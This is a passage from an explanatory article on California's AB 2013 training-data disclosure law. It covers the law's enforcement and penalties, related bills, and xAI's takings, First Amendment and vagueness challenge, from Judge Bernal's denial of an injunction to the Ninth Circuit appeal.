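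The state Attorney General or a local prosecutor would sue the developer in civil court. They would have to show that AB 2013 covers the system and that the summary is missing or inadequate. It is easy to prove that a summary is missing but much harder to prove that one is inadequate, because nobody has defined "high-level". The court could fine the developer up to $2,500 per violation and order it to publish a proper summary.

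The total would depend on how the court counted violations. The maximum would be $30,000 if it counted each of the twelve items missing for one system, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californian users. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. But that company had sent many separate messages, while an AI developer that ignores AB 2013 has failed to post one page, so a low count seems more likely.

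Private individuals can also sue, but Shen and colleagues point out that they must have lost money or property because of the violation, and can win only a court order or their money back. The illustrator would have to show that the missing disclosure cost her money, not just that her drawing was used. A paying subscriber might have a better claim. In 2011 the California Supreme Court allowed buyers of locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." to sue because they said they would not otherwise have bought them. A subscriber would need to argue that a proper summary would have put her off, which is hard to prove if the developer never wrote one.

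These limits give developers a reason to disclose little. A company that names its sources may give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue, and Anthropic's settlement shows how expensive such cases can be. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer could rationally prefer to break AB 2013. The European Union's penalties give developers a stronger reason to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

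A summary's accuracy is also hard to check, because outsiders cannot reconstruct a dataset from the finished model. A regulator would need access to the data or a tip from someone who had seen it. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, which are far easier to test. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that labels misstated the vitamin A and C content of 48% of the products it sampled, yet the agencies responsible for labels later stopped random sampling.

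California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013's disclosure requirement, Popular AI reports. The department may also need more expertise. In August 2025, a legislative committee held back a bill to create an AI team there, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*.

*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the Attorney General had neither issued guidance nor begun any enforcement. No enforcement action has become public since then, although the law remains in force during xAI's appeal. Guidance would matter even without a lawsuit, because if the Attorney General accepted OpenAI's page as sufficient, other developers could safely copy its level of detail.

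### Later bills

The 2025 amendment that corrected the law's grammar did not define "high-level summary", provide a standard form or add a penalty, as the text published by AGORA shows.

AB 412, a separate bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addresses the illustrator's problem more directly. She argues in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412* that copyright owners cannot exercise their rights until they know how developers have used their works. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) entitled owners to a list of their works in a developer's training data. An owner who did not receive the list could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. Unlike a claimant under the Unfair Competition Law, the owner could collect the $1,000 without proving a financial loss.

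OpenAI opposed such a duty. Its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told legislators in December 2025 that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). These contracts help large publishers, but an illustrator without one would still have no way to find out whether OpenAI had used her drawing.

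## xAI's constitutional challenge to AB 2013

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013's first deadline. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, argued that the law takes its property without payment, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. The next day it posted a brief summary of its training data as a precaution.

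### The case so far

On 16 January 2026, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Bonta from enforcing the law during the lawsuit. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) acknowledges that the company had to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that this harm outweighed any harm to the state, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, heard both sides on 23 February. He denied the motion on 4 March because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

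xAI did win one point. California argued that the company lacked standing, meaning that it faced no injury that would entitle it to sue. Bernal disagreed, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, because xAI had complied only in part and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He asked the state for a further filing after the hearing, but xAI complained that the state still had not properly disclosed whether it planned any enforcement, as Weld reported in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026). California might have ended the case early by accepting xAI's summary as sufficient. It would then have had difficulty demanding more detail from anyone else.

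xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. At oral argument on 18 November 2026, it asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. xAI argues as follows:

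1. Trade secrets are property, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).
2. The sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets, because they are valuable to competitors and xAI keeps them confidential.
3. The value of a trade secret lies in excluding others from it, so publication destroys the property.
4. California offers no compensation.
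5. AB 2013 therefore takes xAI's property unlawfully.

The main dispute is over the second step. xAI says competitors who learned its sources would immediately acquire any they lacked. Its motion gives the example of a developer that trains a legal model on less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, while others use the courts' own websites. To show that it protects its data, xAI cites confidentiality agreements with its staff and limits on who can open each dataset and for how long.

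Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

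xAI can probably fix that problem, because courts let companies file confidential evidence under seal. A more serious difficulty is that AB 2013 requires less than the motion suggests, since it asks for neither cleaning methods nor exact sizes. xAI has also given away some details itself, such as its crawler's dates in the European summary for Grok 4.5. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. If the Attorney General accepted those as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show why an equally general summary would harm it more than its competitors.

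The strength of xAI's takings claim also depends on when each model was released. xAI alleges both an outright appropriation, for which the government must always pay, and a regulation so severe that it amounts to a taking. The second allegation depends partly on what the owner could reasonably have expected. In *Monsanto*, a pesticide maker had given data to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Supreme Court held that the company could expect secrecy only for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 covers models released before its enactment, which helps xAI. On that reasoning, the claim is strongest for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which came out before Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024. It is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, released in 2025, when xAI knew what the law would require.

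### Compelled speech and the three tests

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and companies have both. xAI's second claim has these steps:

1. AB 2013 makes xAI publish statements that it would rather not make.
2. Laws that dictate what a speaker must say normally face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.
3. Commercial speech is an exception, but a summary of training data is not commercial speech because it does not propose a sale.
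4. AB 2013 fails strict scrutiny, and would fail an easier test too, because its requirements are poorly matched to the aim of informing consumers.
5. The law therefore violates the First Amendment.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court could apply. The two that are easier to satisfy are named after Supreme Court cases. *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertising by electric utilities. *Zauderer* (1985) concerned a rule for lawyers who advertised that clients would pay no fee unless they won. The lawyers had to add that clients who lost might still owe court costs.

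| Test | What the state must show | Usual result | Position in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive | xAI wants it |
| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Laws can survive | Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive | California and its supporters want it on appeal |

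The choice of test may decide the case. For example, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose when they first used their datasets. Under *Zauderer*, California could defend this requirement by showing that the dates are facts reasonably connected to informing consumers. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI could ask why consumers need the dates when they can already judge how current the data is from the disclosed collection period. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to show that the requirement was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which would be very difficult for such a minor detail.

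Bernal began with strict scrutiny, because AB 2013 requires companies to address the public directly, and then asked whether the summaries were commercial speech. He relied on the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon drug-price disclosure law. Under *Stolfi*, speech that informs people about an actual or potential transaction can be commercial even if it does not advertise anything. Bernal found that the summaries probably qualify because they help people choose between AI models.

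xAI argued that the law's real aim was to find biased data and so influence what its models say. In the extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal replies that the language xAI quoted about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill. Legislative staff had raised bias as well, so he somewhat understated its place in the bill's history. But the law does not require developers to say anything about bias or to change a model.

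He was "inclined" to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He said it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. But he thought later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use or that the law requires more than necessary. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

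This gave xAI a good argument for its appeal. *Central Hudson* requires the state to justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the side with the burden of proof at trial also has it at the preliminary injunction stage. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI contends that California's only stated reason was "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself considered insufficient, and that he speculated the state might find a better one later. California can answer that helping people compare products is more than satisfying their curiosity. But if the Ninth Circuit agrees with xAI about the burden of proof, Bernal's point that the evidence was incomplete would count against the state.

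### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

xAI compares AB 2013 to the law in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case that another of Elon Musk's companies brought. That law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state on how they moderated categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges blocked the reporting requirement under strict scrutiny because it would have made companies give opinions on disputed political subjects, in categories that the state had chosen. They suggested that a state could still require a platform to publish its existing terms of service and moderation policies.

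Bernal found AB 2013 different because it requires information about a product. He saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data. Some consumers might choose a model because of the perceived political slant of its data, but he considered that a legitimate choice.

On appeal, xAI pointed to two items that require developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit group that supports California in the case, replied that neither subject is controversial and that developers write the explanations in their own words. xAI's point has some force for cleaning. If a developer removed posts that it considered racist, its explanation could involve a political judgement about what racism is. But AB 2013 does not require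 the developer to define or even mention racism, whereas AB 587 named the categories. Even if a court found these two items unconstitutional, most of the other ten require only plain facts.

### The vagueness claim

The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause requires laws to give fair notice of what they demand. xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague because it does not define "dataset", "data point" or "high-level summary", and its list of disclosures is open-ended. According to the company, developers cannot know how much to publish, so they must either reveal more than the law requires or risk a penalty, and officials can enforce the law arbitrarily.

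Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but a precise list of items follows it. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty and had not shown that the industry found the term ambiguous. The Ninth Circuit has upheld laws that listed no factors, so AB 2013's open-ended list was probably clear enough.

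These answers do not settle what counts as a data point or how much detail each item needs, which is xAI's main complaint. Bernal also did not decide whether the summary must cover only "training" data or everything used in "development". He said answering this would require evidence about the Legislature's intent and how the industry uses the terms.

xAI also asked whether developers must report on systems that they license from others or build into their own. Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. Although its motion had also called the law vague on its face, he treated the challenge as limited to the law's effect on xAI. A small firm that fine-tunes another company's model, like the maker of the gardening chatbot described earlier, would be better placed to raise this question.

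The vagueness claim also weakens the trade-secret claim. If "high-level" allows summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI can comply without revealing anything valuable. The Attorney General could undermine both claims by issuing guidance that approves such summaries. Guidance requiring developers to name their sources would also answer the vagueness claim, but it would strengthen the trade-secret claim.

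### The arguments on appeal

xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). It argued that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a transaction, and that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. California replied in July that facts that help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

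Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, pointed out that the Supreme Court has said only that commercial speech is "usually defined" by xAI's formula. The group added that tobacco companies have no economic motive to print health warnings, yet courts treat those warnings as commercial speech. It likened AB 2013's disclosures to the ingredient list on food. At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers had also compared training data to ingredients, while arguing that the data was a trade secret. Food companies must list their ingredients but can keep their recipes secret, so which side the comparison helps depends on whether AB 2013 requires only the equivalent of an ingredient list or part of the recipe as well.

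xAI had set out its wider objection in March, in a Supreme Court case about the Oregon drug law. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the company warned that if any information about a product counts as commercial speech, states could make Rolex explain its prices or how it chooses customers for its most coveted watches. But a finding that speech is commercial does not settle a case, since a law must still pass one of the two easier tests. The Oregon law also differs from AB 2013 in a way that helps xAI. Drug companies report to a state agency, which withholds confidential trade secrets when it publishes the reports, while AI developers must publish their summaries themselves and AB 2013 has no trade-secret exemption.

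California has a strong precedent on the choice between the two easier tests. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), which concerned warnings about mobile phone radiation, the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception. A three-judge panel must normally follow the court's earlier decisions, so xAI would probably need a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court to confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertising.

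The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, also supports California, although such groups often oppose laws that compel speech. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute favours relaxed review for laws that help accurate information about products circulate, because people need that information to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

In a third brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers responded to xAI's argument that consumers care about how well a model performs, which they can learn from published tests. They replied that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports. One of their examples is benchmark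 contamination, in which a model has seen a test's questions during training and so gets a misleadingly high score. This is a good reply because it shows that test results can't fully replace information about the data. But AB 2013's summaries are probably too general to reveal contamination, so the example is a better argument for a stricter law than for this one.

### What each outcome would mean

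The case has attracted attention because other laws also require AI companies to publish information. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety frameworks and risk assessments, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI in the Ninth Circuit could threaten both laws, as well as SB 315 in Illinois.

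These laws may be harder to defend than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that courts are more willing to accept requirements to state facts than requirements to make judgements. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required companies to give opinions about harmful content. Publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk also requires a judgement, unlike stating whether training data was licensed. SB 53 would therefore be in serious danger if AB 2013 failed under strict scrutiny.

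The Ninth Circuit has several options:

- **It upholds Bernal's decision under *Zauderer*.** AB 2013 would remain in force, and states would have a strong basis for other factual disclosure laws. xAI could still continue its lawsuit, but its speech claim would be much weaker.
- **It upholds the decision under *Central Hudson*.** AB 2013 would remain in force, but California would have to show with evidence that the summaries help consumers and that the law demands no more than necessary. Companies would have a better chance of challenging other disclosure laws.
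- **It sides with xAI on trade secrets or vagueness.** This would do less damage to other laws. SB 53, for example, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. The Legislature could add a similar exemption to AB 2013, or define "high-level summary".
- **It applies strict scrutiny and sides with xAI.** AB 2013 would probably not survive, and many other disclosure laws would be open to challenge, including some that have nothing to do with AI.

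The judges could also send the case back to Bernal with instructions to apply a different test or to put the burden of proof on the state.

Even if xAI wins completely, an injunction would probably cover only xAI, so other developers would have to comply with AB 2013 or bring their own cases. The company asked for an injunction against any enforcement of the law, but in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would bind only federal courts in its nine states. Judges in New York and Illinois could reject it, although several of the largest AI companies are based in California, where it would apply.

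Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, expects the courts to favour California, and a spokesperson for another group on its brief put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low", Transformer reports. Both support the law. xAI could lose the appeal and still win the lawsuit, because the Ninth Circuit is reviewing only the refusal of a preliminary injunction.
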